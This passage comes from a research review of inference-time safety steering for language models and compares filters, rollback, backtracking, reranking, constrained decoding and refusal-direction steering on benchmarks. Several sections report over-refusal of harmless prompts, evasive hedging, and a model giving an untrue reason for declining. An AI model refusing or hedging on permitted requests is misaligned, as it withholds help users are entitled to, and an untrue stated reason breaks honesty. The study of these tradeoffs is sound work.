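For HH-RLHF, they also split the results by whether the unsteered answer was already safe. On the safe answers, the older methods lost helpfulness and moved away from the original text, while value filtering showed no significant loss. On the unsafe answers, the four methods performed about equally well. Over all answers, value filtering was about as helpful as the older methods at the same level of safety, and sometimes more helpful. It had no such advantage on PKU-SafeRLHF.

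The value filter's clearest advantage was that it left many of the unsteered answers unchanged, whereas the older methods changed every one. Random sampling may explain part of this gap. The filter keeps the first token it draws unless that token fails the test, while controlled decoding makes a new random choice at every step, so controlled decoding would write a different answer even with λ close to zero. A second unsteered answer to each prompt would have shown how much similarity sampling alone removes. Sampling doesn't easily explain the loss of helpfulness on safe answers, so that loss is better evidence that steering makes answers worse.

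The next table shows how the value filter performed on HH-RLHF as the researchers raised the target rate of unnecessary interventions. Without steering, 84% of answers were harmless.

| Target rate | Answers left unchanged | Harmless | Helpful |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 83% | 83.0% | 50.0% |
| 25% | 64% | 89.5% | 47.5% |
| 45% | 44% | 93.5% | 45.0% |
| 65% | 31% | 96.0% | 43.0% |
| 85% | 13% | 96.0% | 42.0% |

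When the target allowed changes to 5% of safe answers, the filter rarely interfered with them but produced no measurable gain in safety. It needed a target of 45% to remove more than half of the unsafe answers. The guarantee on unnecessary interventions is therefore most useful to operators who will accept either weak protection or frequent changes to safe answers.

Helpfulness fell by 8 points from the weakest steering setting to the strongest. Each figure has a standard error of about 3.5 points, so chance could account for some of the fall. Another part is an intended effect of steering, because the judge is told to rate working directions for a crime as helpful and a refusal or a safe alternative as unhelpful. If a user asks how to carjack someone and steering replaces the method with advice on avoiding carjackers, the helpfulness score drops. The split between safe and unsafe answers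 is therefore more informative than the overall average.

The same small model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, labeled the classifier's training data and judged the final answers for safety and helpfulness. If it consistently misjudges some kind of answer, the classifier learns the same mistake and the evaluation can't reveal it. Its safety labels matched the researchers' own on 91% of 280 examples. All four methods used the same classifier, so the shared judge probably distorts the size of the safety gains more than the ranking of the methods. Nobody checked the answers for factual accuracy, so a safe, relevant answer with a wrong date or dose could still count as helpful.

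In some of the published examples, an unnecessary intervention made the answer less safe. When asked how to make a crack pipe, unsteered Mistral warned about the law and the effects of drug abuse. The filtered version gave a similar warning, then an overview of how such pipes are usually made. Changing a token leads the model to a different continuation, which the classifier must judge again and can misjudge. These examples were selected, so they don't show how often this happens.

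### Contrastive decoding and rollback

Always-on steering can do much more damage than the value filter did. Hu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *CARE*, began with contrastive decoding, a simpler relative of expert and anti-expert decoding. The main model was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and the anti-expert was an uncensored version of it with instructions to behave unsafely. They computed

steered logits = z − α · z′

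where z is the main model's logits and z′ the uncensored model's. Raising α from 0 to 1 cut the share of harmful answers to BeaverTails prompts from 12.3% to 6.6%. Over the same range, quality on answers that needed no intervention fell from 64.5 to almost zero. The quality score is the percentage of comparisons with GPT-4o's answer that the steered answer won, with GPT-4o as the judge.

The formula probably explains much of this collapse. On a harmless question, the two models should largely agree. If both produce the same logits z, the steered logits are (1 − α) · z, which is the same as raising the temperature to 1/(1 − α). An α of 0.5 then acts like a temperature of 2, and an α of 1 makes every token equally likely. DExperts avoids this because it leaves the main model's logits unchanged wherever its two extra models agree. SafeDecoding (2024) also contrasts two models, but it uses a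 small safety expert to amplify safe tokens. The near-zero score is therefore good evidence against this formula at high strength, but it only weakly counts against contrastive methods in general.

Hu and colleagues' own system, CARE, intervenes only when a guard model, a classifier for unsafe text, flags the answer. The guard checks the answer every 20 tokens while CARE holds back the latest 40 tokens from the user. If the guard flags the text, CARE deletes the hidden tokens and generates them again, up to five times. It can do this by plain resampling, contrastive decoding or ARGS. It can also prompt the model to criticise its own answer, starting with an apology, and use the criticism as the next part of the text.

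| Method | Harmful answers | Suppression rate | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive decoding throughout, α = 1 | 6.55% | 47% | 0.01 |
| ARGS throughout, strongest setting | 11.59% | 6% | 53.12 |
| Rollback and plain resampling | 10.06% | 18% | 58.34 |
| Rollback and ARGS | 6.59% | 46% | 56.20 |
| Rollback and contrastive decoding | 4.57% | 63% | 49.63 |
| Rollback and self-critique | 4.53% | 63% | 55.95 |

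At a suppression rate of about 46%, rollback with ARGS kept nearly all of the quality that always-on contrastive decoding lost. At 63%, quality was 2.4 points lower with self-critique than with plain resampling, and 8.7 points lower with contrastive decoding. When Hu and colleagues let contrastive decoding continue for the rest of an answer after the first alarm, harmful answers fell further, to 3.5%, but quality dropped to 45.4. Limiting when and how long steering acts seems to matter more here than the choice of formula.

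Suppressing more harmful answers also made users wait longer. With self-critique, users waited an average of 57 tokens while the system held back or rewrote text. A larger buffer reduced harmful answers to about 1%, but it increased the wait to 120 tokens and gradually lowered quality.

The quality score is a poor measure of accuracy or refusal. A model with 7 billion parameters won more than half of its comparisons with GPT-4o, which suggests that the judge was rewarding something besides correct information. The self-critique also appears in the visible answer, so a reply can turn into an apology partway through. If the guard is triggered by mistake, the critique prompt still describes the user's request as harmful, and the assistant may apologise for a good answer. The average quality score doesn't show how often this happens.

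### Models trained to backtrack

Some developers train the model to detect its own mistakes instead of running a separate guard. In *Backtracking Improves Generation Safety*, Zhang, Chi and colleagues (2024) taught two models to emit a reset marker when an answer became unsafe. The program shows the user only the text after the marker. The researchers used MT-Bench, the set of conversation tasks graded by another model, to compare these models with versions trained on the same data without resets.

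| Model | MT-Bench without resets | MT-Bench with resets | Share of safety prompts with a reset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 5.20 | 4.96 | 60.6% |
| Llama-3-8B | 6.68 | 7.12 | 49.9% |

The scores moved in opposite directions, so they don't show a consistent loss. Because the models almost never used the marker outside the safety tests, MT-Bench mainly measured the effect of the extra training rather than of backtracking itself.

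Many of the resets on safety prompts were probably unnecessary. The Llama model reset half of its answers, although the version without resets gave unsafe answers to only 5% of the same prompts. The reset model may have started more unsafe answers because it had learned to recover from them, but Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that false alarms occurred. They found that resets made users wait about a second longer for the first useful word and reduced usable text per second by 12%. A small negative logit bias on the reset marker removed most of that slowdown and kept safety at a similar level.

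Restarting a long answer is wasteful when only one sentence is at fault. In *BSAFE*, Sel, Li and colleagues (2025) trained models to mark the offending passage and rewrite only that part. In one example, an answer about good leaders contains the sentence "He is smart and confident", and the correction changes only "He" to "They". The trained models scored within half a point of ordinary instruction-tuned ones on GSM8K and on MATH, a set of competition problems. However, the training data included practice problems from both tests, which could have hidden a loss. The researchers did not test helpfulness or over-refusal, so their results support only the claim that mathematical ability survived this training.

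### Reranking with a refusal in reserve

Nguyen and Tran-Thanh (2026), in *Safety Game*, rerank complete answers with a standard refusal among the candidates, and score every answer relative to that refusal. If Mᵢ is how much more helpful answer i is than the refusal, and Δᵢ how much riskier, the program chooses probabilities πᵢ that

maximise Σ πᵢMᵢ, subject to Σ πᵢΔᵢ ≤ T

where T is a budget for extra risk. It then draws one answer with those probabilities.

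Suppose a user asks which cleaning products are dangerous to mix. A full answer has a helpfulness gain of 4 and an extra risk of 2, a vague answer has 0.5 for both, and a refusal has 0 for both. With a risk budget of 2, the program always gives the full answer. With a budget of 1, it gives the full answer half the time and refuses the other half. It never gives the vague answer, which gains less helpfulness per unit of risk. Tightening the budget therefore replaces some full answers with refusals, and two users who ask the same question can get different responses.

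Nguyen and Tran-Thanh measured this shift on TruthfulQA. Each model wrote ten short answers per question and rated its own answers for helpfulness and risk. The score is how often the selected answer is closer in wording to the true reference answers than to the false ones. The hard limit follows the formula above, and the soft limit permits small overruns.

| Model | Setting | Score | Refusals |
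|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | Without Safety Game | 46.2 | – |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Soft limit | 43.7 | 0% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Hard limit | 51.4 | 38.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Without Safety Game | 47.7 | – |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Soft limit | 50.0 | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Hard limit | 50.4 | 16.8% |

The smaller model's score rose only when the program could refuse, and the program then refused more than a third of the questions. The larger model's score rose almost as much without refusals as with them, so refusing one question in six added only 0.4 points. Most TruthfulQA questions concern harmless misconceptions, so most of these refusals were over-refusals.

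The scoring may also favour refusals. TruthfulQA lists "I have no comment" as a true answer to many of its questions, so a refusal can count as a success. In the multiple-choice tests in the same paper, Nguyen and Tran-Thanh count a refusal as wrong, so refusing can raise the TruthfulQA score but lower the multiple-choice score.

Over-refusal was much rarer on everyday requests to a stronger model. The researchers used 50 ordinary prompts and 50 borderline ones about medicine, finance, security and law. GPT-OSS-20B, an open OpenAI model, wrote four answers to each prompt, and a judge compared the selected answers with reference answers.

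| Selection rule | Wins, ordinary prompts | Wins, borderline prompts | Refusals out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most helpful answer | 97% | 98% | 0 |
| Most helpful answer below a risk threshold | 95% | 96% | 0 |
| Safety Game | 93% | 97% | 3 |

One answer is worth two percentage points, so these differences are too small to rank the rules, but they make a large loss unlikely on prompts like these. The safety classifier, Llama Guard, labeled nearly all the candidates safe, so the rules had little to change.

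A third trial tested whether a reranker that ranks replies only by safety picks uninformative ones. It used 440 harmful requests from SORRY-Bench, each with 16 ready-made replies that people had labelled as compliance or refusal. Another model graded the selected refusals from 1 to 3, where 1 is a flat refusal, 2 a vague or standard explanation, and 3 a refusal that offers relevant safe information.

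Choosing the reply that Llama Guard rated safest gave an acceptable answer to 436 of the 440 requests, with an average grade of 1.99. Safety Game, using the same safety scores, gave 419 acceptable answers with an average grade of 2.11. At the strictest budget tested, it also reached 436, and its average grade fell to 1.98. The safest choices were therefore slightly less informative refusals, but typically they gave a standard explanation rather than a flat "no". Even this small difference in grades may be unreliable, because some methods in another comparison averaged as little as 0.74 on the same scale, whose minimum is 1. The averages may therefore include failed gradings counted as zero.

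In theory, picking the best of many candidates can favour replies that the scorer wrongly rates highly. This trial showed little sign of that for safety, even though Llama Guard agreed with the human labels on only 75% of individual replies. Its top choice was much more reliable than its average judgement. But the trial used only 16 candidates, and an assistant should have refused every request in it. A reranker that prefers refusals would look good on such a test but could do badly on harmless questions that sound dangerous.

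### Telling a hedge from a refusal

Measuring evasive hedging separately requires checking whether each answer openly declines and whether it gives what the user asked for. An answer that does neither is a hedge. In the earlier painkiller example, "I can't give medical advice" would have been a refusal, not a hedge. An honest "I don't know" isn't a hedge either, because the user learns that the information is missing.

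The judge that Einbinder and colleagues used puts refusals, hedges and safe substitutes into a single "unhelpful" category, which hides the differences between them. In one of their examples, a user asked for tips for an aspiring jewel thief, and the steered model gave advice on learning to appraise and collect jewellery instead of refusing or answering the question. In Zhang and colleagues' example, a user requested a manifesto urging workers to commit violence, and after a reset the model replied that it wasn't sure it understood the question. The model was right to withhold the manifesto, but its stated reason was almost certainly untrue, and such a reply still receives the highest safety score.

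Moderation scores can't detect hedging either. In *Test-Time Safety Alignment*, Saglam and Kalogerias (2026) adjust the numerical representation of a prompt's words until OpenAI's moderation service gives the response a harm score below 0.1. They tested 210 harmless prompts with suspicious wording on five models. Harm scores did not rise for any of them, and the researchers conclude that already-safe responses stayed substantively intact. Most safe responses should be unchanged, since the procedure stops as soon as a response scores below the limit. But as the researchers explain, the score measures how harmful the text is, not whether the model complied. If the adjustment turned a useful answer that scored 0.15 into a vague one that scored 0.01, the change would count as an improvement. For prompts that did need adjustment, the process took 8 to 29 seconds on average, depending on the model.

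The three-point scale in *Safety Game* comes closest to separating these outcomes, because its middle grade identifies vague and standard replies. But Nguyen and Tran-Thanh applied it only to refusals of harmful requests, where declining is correct, so a vague reply to a harmless medical question would not be graded. These trials therefore mostly don't measure hedging on harmless questions, and a low refusal count is not evidence that users got answers.

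### Is a refusal better than a wrong answer?

A user can recognize an open refusal and look elsewhere, but may not notice a confident error. If a wrong answer is k times as bad as a refusal, refusing is better whenever the chance of error is above 1/k. A wrong drug dose might be 20 times as bad as no answer, so an assistant should refuse once the chance of error exceeds 5%. Getting a minor film character's name wrong might be no worse than refusing, so the assistant should nearly always try to answer. A hedge can be worse than an open refusal because the user may spend time reading it or mistake its general cautions for the answer.

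The opposing view is that the user leaves without the information they came for in either case. Someone who gets no reply about mixing two medicines may guess or find a worse source. Refusals can also far outnumber the errors they prevent, as they did for the larger model on TruthfulQA.

The argument for refusal also assumes that the assistant refuses when it is likely to be wrong, but safety steering triggers refusals for a different reason. In *Safety Game*, the refusal replaces answers that look risky, even if they are correct. For example, refusing to give the list of cleaning products that produce toxic gas when mixed prevents no error and withholds a warning. The advantage of refusal over error therefore supports declining when steering has removed the true answer, but it is a weak defence of refusals triggered by a safety score alone.

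The right balance between wrong answers and refusals depends on how an assistant is used, so accuracy alone isn't enough to choose between two assistants. Suppose one answers 80 of 100 questions correctly, gets 15 wrong and refuses 5, while another answers 70 correctly, gets 5 wrong and refuses 25. The first is more accurate, but the second does less harm overall if a wrong answer is more than twice as harmful as a refusal.

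## Experiments on reasoning and code under output constraints

A calculation or program leaves little room for altered wording, because each step uses the results of earlier ones and a single changed token can make the final answer wrong. Researchers can check most answers in mathematics and code automatically, so they can measure the loss in accuracy without relying on a judge's opinion.

### How one banned word changes a calculation

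Suppose a farm has 48 hens, a fox kills a quarter of them, and the farmer then buys 10 more. The correct answer is 48 − 12 + 10 = 46. A model calculates that a quarter of 48 is 12 and continues "so the fox", but a violence filter blocks the word "kills".

| Next word | Unsteered | "kills" banned | Final answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| kills | 80% | 0% | 46 |
| eats | 10% | 50% | 46 |
| leaves | 6% | 30% | 22 |
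| spares | 4% | 20% | 22 |

If the model writes "leaves 12 hens", it adds the 10 new hens to 12 and gets 22. The addition is correct, but 12 is the wrong starting number. The ban raises the chance of a wrong answer from 10% to 50%, even though "eats" would have worked as well as "kills".

This can happen at many points in a long solution. If steering has a 5% chance of diverting each of ten steps, and the model never recovers, only about 60% of solutions stay on course. A model that checks its work may start again after finding that the fox took only a quarter of the hens. The loss therefore depends on how often steering diverts the model and how often the model catches the mistake.

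### Code that has to be secure and correct

In secure code generation, the flagged content is code with a known type of vulnerability. Unit tests, which run a program on sample inputs and check the results, show whether the steered model's code still works.

Earlier studies often measured only security. SVEN, a method that adds trained vectors to a model's input to favour secure code, was scored by the share of distinct, compilable programs that were secure. *Constrained Decoding for Secure Code Generation* (Fu, Baker and colleagues, 2024) showed that this measure can mislead. In one case, the SVEN model wrote only comments, which counted as secure because comments cannot contain a vulnerability. SVEN raised the security rate of CodeGen-2.7B, a small code model, from 54% to 72%, but the share of programs that were both secure and correct rose only from 26% to 29%, and the share that were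 correct fell from 50% to 43%.

Fu and colleagues built CodeGuard+, a benchmark of 91 tasks in C, C++ and Python that covers 34 types of vulnerability. Their main measure, secure-pass@1, is the chance that a single generated program passes both the unit tests and a security check. Pass@1 is the chance that it passes the unit tests, whether or not it passes the security check. A program fails the security check if either of two standard code analysers finds a problem.

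The researchers then steered several models with constrained beam sampling, which develops several partial answers, or beams, in parallel. It blocks some phrases and forces others into the code, such as the function `snprintf` in place of the riskier `sprintf`, or a check that an array index is within bounds. The table compares this method with unconstrained beam sampling.

| Model | Correct, unconstrained | Correct, constrained | Secure and correct, unconstrained | Secure and correct, constrained |
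|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeGen-2.7B | 61.4% | 61.1% | 33.8% | 51.3% |
| StarCoder2-3B | 77.6% | 70.8% | 46.1% | 59.6% |
| CodeGemma-7B | 78.4% | 76.2% | 50.5% | 59.3% |
| Llama3-8B | 82.2% | 72.2% | 49.9% | 58.5% |
| DeepseekCoder-33B | 80.7% | 71.9% | 46.6% | 58.0% |
| CodeLlama-34B | 81.7% | 69.8% | 49.0% | 60.9% |

All six models wrote more code that was both secure and correct, but overall correctness fell by 7 to 12 points in four of them. For every 100 programs from CodeLlama, the number that worked but were insecure fell by 24, from 33 to 9, while secure, working programs and programs that failed the unit tests each rose by 12.

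The apparent loss in pass@1 depends on the baseline. Fu and colleagues' headline chart shows a loss of 5.6 points for CodeLlama because it compares constrained decoding with unconstrained top-p sampling, which scored only 75.5%. The loss is 11.8 points when the baseline is unconstrained beam sampling, which isolates the effect of the constraints.

The setting also favoured the method. People wrote the constraints for each task by hand, knowing which vulnerability the task was likely to trigger. The method could make up to 100 attempts to collect ten programs that satisfied the constraints. If none did, the task scored zero, so some of the lost correctness may come from tasks that had no program to test, not from programs that failed.

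A second method, MuCoLa, adjusts all the tokens of a program together instead of writing from left to right. With StarCoder2-3B, it made a larger share of the correct programs secure, but correctness fell to 46%, so the share of programs that were both secure and correct dropped from 46% to 40%. Fu and colleagues found that MuCoLa had trouble telling "[" from "(", a mistake that rarely matters in prose but can break a program. Security checks must also come in the right place, because checking that a pointer is valid gives no protection if the program has already used it.

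*Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of ways to improve generated code, describes a less favourable re-evaluation of CodeGuard+. It found small or negative security gains on Mistral, a model the original trials did not include, and indentation errors in most of the method's outputs for CodeLlama and Mistral. In Python, indentation determines which lines belong to a loop or a condition, so these errors can stop a program from running or change what it does. The re-evaluation used a script to repair them before testing, so its correctness scores do not reflect them.

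Newer methods replace the handwritten rules with a model. In co-decoding, a small security model runs alongside the main one and steers it towards secure tokens. On DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, *DeepGuard* (2026) reports a pass@1 of 88.5% for its own method, 85.7% for SVEN and 84.2% for CoSec, a co-decoding method. *CoGate* (2026), which also uses co-decoding, criticises existing work on secure code for still evaluating security and correctness separately.

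Combining output constraints with activation steering can reduce the loss of correctness. *Security-by-Design for LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026) steers a model's activations towards secure code, which by itself lowered CodeLlama's pass@1 from 68.1% to 65.7%, according to *Beyond Passing Tests*. Adding this steering to the constraints from CodeGuard+ raised correctness by 6.9 points on average, and secure-pass@1 by 1.8 points, compared with the constraints alone. A plausible explanation is that steering makes the required phrases more likely, so the constraints force fewer unlikely tokens.

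### Forcing answers into a format

Many programs need a model's answer in JSON, a data format with strict rules for brackets, quotation marks and field names. Forcing a model to write JSON uses the same operation as a token ban, so it can show how that operation affects reasoning. It is not safety steering, however, because it restricts the form of the answer rather than its content.

In *The Hidden Cost of Structure*, Schall and de Melo (2025) tested 11 open models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. On SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages, they counted how often a model's output contained the correct answer. All six models trained to follow instructions scored 2 to 11 points lower when they had to answer in JSON. One question was how engineers had made a steam engine's valve overlap a port. Without constraints, Llama 3.1 answered correctly that they had lengthened the valve's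 rubbing surfaces. In JSON, it instead copied a phrase about the effect of the overlap.

Constraints improved only two of the five base models on SQuAD, although Schall and de Melo conclude that base models often benefit from them. Llama 3 8B rose from 42.5% to 59.6% and Mistral 7B from 64.7% to 71.5%, but OLMo 7B fell from 72.0% to 38.0%, and both DeepSeek models lost more than 17 percentage points.

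Schall and de Melo also examined questions that a model had answered correctly only without constraints, and found that the models were less confident in the first token of the answer when they had to write JSON. They attribute the errors to this lower confidence, since the format blocks the natural phrasing a model would otherwise use and leaves it with less likely alternatives.

Results on biographies appear to contradict this. Five of the six instruction-trained models had a higher share of supported claims in JSON than in free text. But four of those five made fewer than half as many claims in JSON, so the models may have been more accurate mainly because they attempted less.

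### The value of drafting first

If constraints do harm by making a model write unlikely tokens, they should do less harm when the required tokens are already likely. Reddy, Walker and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* by having the model first answer freely, then write the JSON version with its draft in the input.

Reddy and colleagues measure the change by KL divergence, which adds up over the tokens of an answer. If a format forces three tokens that each had a probability of only 5% under the model, the total is already 9 nats.

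In one of their examples, the model had to solve 3(2x − 1) = 81 for x in a format with space only for the final answer. Under this constraint, it answered 27, the intermediate value of 2x − 1. When it first wrote a draft without the constraint, it gave the correct answer, 14, with near certainty.

In the main experiments, the format also had a list for the solution steps, so a lack of space for working doesn't explain those losses. On GSM8K, drafting first raised accuracy from 15.2% to 39.0% for Llama 3.2 1B and from 86.4% to 95.2% for the largest model, Qwen2.5 14B. The next table gives accuracy on 500 competition problems from MATH.

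| Model size | Free answer | JSON requested in the prompt | JSON enforced | Free draft, then JSON enforced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 24.6% | 20.6% | 6.0% | 19.8% |
| 1.5B | 45.6% | 41.4% | 15.0% | 38.2% |
| 3B | 54.2% | 50.3% | 33.4% | 46.8% |
| 7B | 71.4% | 71.2% | 43.6% | 52.8% |
| 8B | 39.2% | 38.0% | 28.6% | 35.0% |
| 14B | 76.0% | 70.8% | 47.6% | 58.6% |

These results bear on a dispute that began with *Let Me Speak Freely?* (Tam et al., 2024). According to *Suffix-Constrained Greedy Search Algorithms for Causal Language Models* (Hammal, Zweigenbaum and Corro, 2026), that paper found that asking for JSON greatly reduced performance on reasoning tasks and that enforcing the format reduced it further. An obvious objection is that a poor prompt could cause the loss even if enforcement were harmless.

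There is evidence for both sides. Schall and de Melo found that the Mistral 7B base model scored 71.5% on SQuAD with a prompt written for JSON, but 4.6% when they enforced JSON without adapting the prompt. However, most instruction-trained models were much less sensitive to this mismatch. In the table above, requesting JSON lowered scores by at most 5.2 points, while enforcing it lowered them by a further 9 to 28.

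Unlikely tokens may not explain all of that further loss. A model that is only asked for JSON can ignore the request and reason in prose first, and the test still accepts its answer. Enforcing JSON removes that option. Drafting restores it, but recovers only a third to a half of the loss in 7B and 14B, compared with most of it in the other four models. Copying a finished answer into JSON should be easy, but the notation of mathematical answers may cause some of the remaining errors.

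Applying the constraint late can avoid the loss. Hammal and colleagues let OLMo 2 reason freely and constrained only the final statement of its answer. Across five sets of questions, this did not lower scores and sometimes raised them. The improvement came partly from answers being easier to mark. In one case, the unconstrained model correctly concluded that "you can make 576 hash browns out of 96 potatoes", but the marking program took the last number in the text, 96, as the answer.

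### Banning "wait" from a chain of thought

Reasoning models write a long chain of thought before they answer, often using "wait" or "hmm" when they stop to check a result or try another approach. Steering can send a solution off course, and removing these words might keep the model from recovering.

In *Wait, We Don't Need to "Wait"! Removing Thinking Tokens Improves Reasoning Efficiency*, Wang, Feng and colleagues (2025) tested such a ban as a way to save computing time. They gave large negative logits to every token that contained a word from a list including "wait", "but", "however", "check" and "maybe". They manually exempted obvious false matches, such as "Ohio", which contains "oh". The table shows accuracy on AMC and AIME, two American mathematics competitions, before and after the ban.

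| Model | AMC 2023 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | Reduction in length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 91.3% → 95.5% | 73.3% → 71.3% | 66.7% → 68.0% | 16–31% |
| Phi-4 Reasoning Plus | 90.0% → 96.0% | 70.0% → 69.3% | 59.3% → 62.7% | 23–28% |
| Qwen3-32B | 97.5% → 96.7% | 81.3% → 83.3% | 66.7% → 64.4% | 13–16% |

Each year's AIME has only 30 problems, so a two-point change averaged over five runs is less than one problem per run. The results rule out a large loss in these three models but don't establish a gain. Some of the increases may also come from the length limit, because solutions still unfinished at 32,768 tokens counted as wrong. *Do Thinking Tokens Help or Trap?* (2025) supports this explanation. It found that penalising similar words left accuracy on MATH problems nearly unchanged and shortened answers by about 1,000 tokens, while the share of failures due to excessive reflection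 or cut-off answers fell from 86% to 37%.

The ban probably does little harm because the model still checks its work without the banned words. On one AMC problem, unsteered Qwen3-32B derived essentially the same algebra five times. With the ban, it still discarded a false solution and tested the final one in both equations. *Efficient Reasoning Through Suppression of Self-Affirmation Reflections in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes a gentler version that blocks "wait" only where the model gives it a low probability. This version kept performance intact, and the model could still use other words to introduce the checks it needed.

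The ban did more harm to smaller Qwen3 models. These models are distilled, meaning they learned to reason by imitating text from a stronger model, while the 32B version learned by reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers. Wang and colleagues report that the distilled models lost over 5 points on AIME 2024 and over 12 on AIME 2025, and suggest that these models depend more on the exact form of the reasoning they imitated. The models also differ in size, so the comparison doesn't prove that distillation is the cause.

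The ban also lowered accuracy on questions about images. Kimi-VL, a model that reasons about pictures, wrote 60% less on the EMMA-mini test, but its accuracy fell from 34.8% to 27.5%. Testing the ban only on QwQ-32B's mathematics would have missed both kinds of loss.

### The safety tax of retraining

The "safety tax" is the reasoning ability that a model loses through safety training. Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, trained a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model on three safety datasets. Average accuracy on four reasoning tests fell from 57.8% to between 18.5% and 40.7%. When the model first rewrote the training examples in its own words, accuracy after training was 42.3% to 48.7%. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, reduced the loss further by removing the part of each safety update that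 conflicted with reasoning. Their 7B model's average score on mathematics, coding and knowledge fell from 65.5 to 64.8, while other training methods lowered it to between 60.0 and 63.9.

These figures cannot be used to estimate how much steering degrades a model's output. Retraining affects every problem, including harmless arithmetic, whereas a filter cannot change the answer to an arithmetic problem if it never intervenes on it. The safety tax also depends heavily on the data used for retraining, and steering doesn't retrain the model.

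### What applies to safety steering

CodeGuard+ is the closest of these experiments to safety steering, because its constraints target unwanted content and its tests check whether the code still works. Its results are good reason to expect some loss of correctness when a filter requires particular wording. But its constraints mostly require specific content, whereas a safety filter usually only forbids content, so the 7-to-12-point losses may not apply to a chat assistant.

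The JSON losses are an even poorer guide to how much harm a blocklist would do. In Reddy and colleagues' example, the format permitted only about 1% of the vocabulary, while a blocklist permits nearly all of it. Banning a word that the model gave a 1% chance shifts the distribution by 0.01 nats, compared with 9 nats for the three forced tokens. However, the link between unlikely tokens and errors should apply more widely. A safety ban should do little harm to reasoning that would rarely use the banned words, but it could seriously harm a dosage calculation or a chemistry problem that depends on them. O'Brien and colleagues provide more direct evidence that safety steering can damage arithmetic, as steering with their refusal feature lowered accuracy on GSM8K.

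Drafting first may help less with banned content than with formats. A free draft protects the reasoning from steering and makes JSON tokens more likely in the final answer, but it can also make a banned word more likely. In the earlier Nobel example, the model gave "dynamite" a probability of 80%, and the loss from banning it was 1.61 nats. If a draft that names dynamite raises that probability to 99%, the loss grows to 4.61 nats, because the final answer must come from the remaining 1%. The model would reason correctly and then have to state something else. Drafting would help only if the final answer could leave out the flagged content and still be true.

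The experiments with "wait" support the narrower conclusion that a model can stop using a common word without losing accuracy if other words serve the same function. "Wait" introduces a check but conveys none of the facts in the problem. A ban on "kills" is equally harmless if the model uses "eats" instead, but not if it uses "leaves".

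## Experiments that steer internal activations toward refusal

Activation steering can harm a model's performance on tasks unrelated to the flagged content, because it changes the numbers from which the model computes every token. Banning a word, by contrast, does little harm to a calculation that never uses that word. In some experiments, steering a model toward refusal has left it unable to do school arithmetic.

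### Finding a refusal direction

Sheng, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaSteer*, describe the usual recipe. Developers run the model on prompts that it refuses and prompts that it answers, and record its activations at the last token of each prompt. They average each group and subtract the second average from the first. The result, r, is the refusal direction. During generation, the program adds it to the activations h at chosen layers:

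h′ = h + λr

Here λ is the strength. A positive λ makes refusal more likely and a negative one makes compliance more likely. *What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026) describes a version that repeats the addition at every token. PPLM also edits activations but recalculates the change at each step, whereas r is the same for every prompt.

Suppose a model had two activations instead of thousands. They average (4, 1) on refused prompts and (1, 2) on answered ones, so r, the difference, is (3, −1). Adding r at a strength of 1 changes a maths problem's activations from (1, 3) to (4, 2). The first number now matches the average for refused prompts, but the second has changed too. If the model uses the second number to keep track of a quantity, its arithmetic may go wrong. This can happen because r includes every average difference between the two groups of prompts, whether or not it has to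 do with refusal.

Editing output probabilities has more limited effects than changing activations. Banning the word "dynamite" leaves the relative probabilities of the other words unchanged, while a change in an early layer can reorder all of them. A ban also affects later predictions only by changing which word the model writes. An activation change alters how the model represents the text it has already read, so later predictions can differ even if the model writes the same words.

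O'Brien and colleagues used features from their auxiliary network, a sparse autoencoder, instead of averages. They placed it after the sixth of Phi-3 Mini's 32 layers, where it represents each token with 32 active features and rebuilds the activations from them. To steer the model, they clamped a feature, holding it at a fixed value whatever the text. Clamping an inactive feature to 12 amounts to adding 12 times its direction, so the two methods are closely related.

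### Constant steering on Phi-3 Mini

The researchers collected 52 candidate features from one refusal of the Molotov cocktail request. They clamped each to 12 and measured refusals on 250 prompts from Wild Guard, a collection of safe and unsafe requests. Feature 22373 raised refusals of unsafe prompts the most, so they chose it for the main experiments. The refusal rates in the table come from the larger Wild Guard test.

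| Setting | Unsafe prompts refused | Safe prompts refused | MMLU | TruthfulQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 58.3% | 6.0% | 68.8% | 65.0% | 82.5% |
| Feature 22373 at 10 | 90.7% | 40.6% | 58.6% | 60.1% | 70.0% |
| Feature 22373 at 12 | 96.0% | 68.4% | 36.0% | 53.8% | 35.6% |
| Feature 20528 at 12 | 79.1% | 19.5% | 57.5% | 55.2% | 76.9% |
| Feature 22373 at 12, flagged prompts only | 85.9% | 9.1% | 66.2% | 65.7% | 84.7% |

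Raising the clamp from 10 to 12 increased refusals of unsafe prompts by 5 points and lowered MMLU by another 23 points and GSM8K by another 34. The MMLU loss tripled. It would have grown by only 44% under Wolf and colleagues' theory, in which the loss increases with the square of the steering strength. That law applies to weak steering, and a clamp of 12 is probably well outside its range.

The steered model refused none of the benchmark questions, so it lost points by answering incorrectly. On MMLU it chose option C far more often than the other letters. Its accuracy on high school world history fell from 81% to 27%, close to the 25% that guessing would give, while its accuracy on college mathematics fell only from 35% to 30%. The loss seems to have depended more on how well the model knew a subject before steering than on how dangerous the subject sounded.

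The damage seems to come from forcing a feature to a high value, whatever the feature stands for. Running the autoencoder without clamping any feature lowered the MMLU score by 2 points and did not lower the other test scores, so the autoencoder itself did little damage. Clamping a feature linked to philosophy could hurt accuracy even more than clamping the refusal feature. With the philosophy feature clamped, the model wrote that Alan Turing created the Teenage Mutant Ninja Turtles.

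Gentler steering reduced accuracy much less, but it worked only against some attacks. Clamping features 22373 and 20528 to 4 cut the success rate of one attack, which appends an optimised string of characters to a harmful request, from 54% to 13%. The MMLU score fell by 3 points and the GSM8K score rose slightly. Against an attack in which a second model keeps rewriting the request, clamping feature 22373 to 4 lowered the success rate only from 91% to 87%. Lowering it to 10% required clamping the feature to 12.

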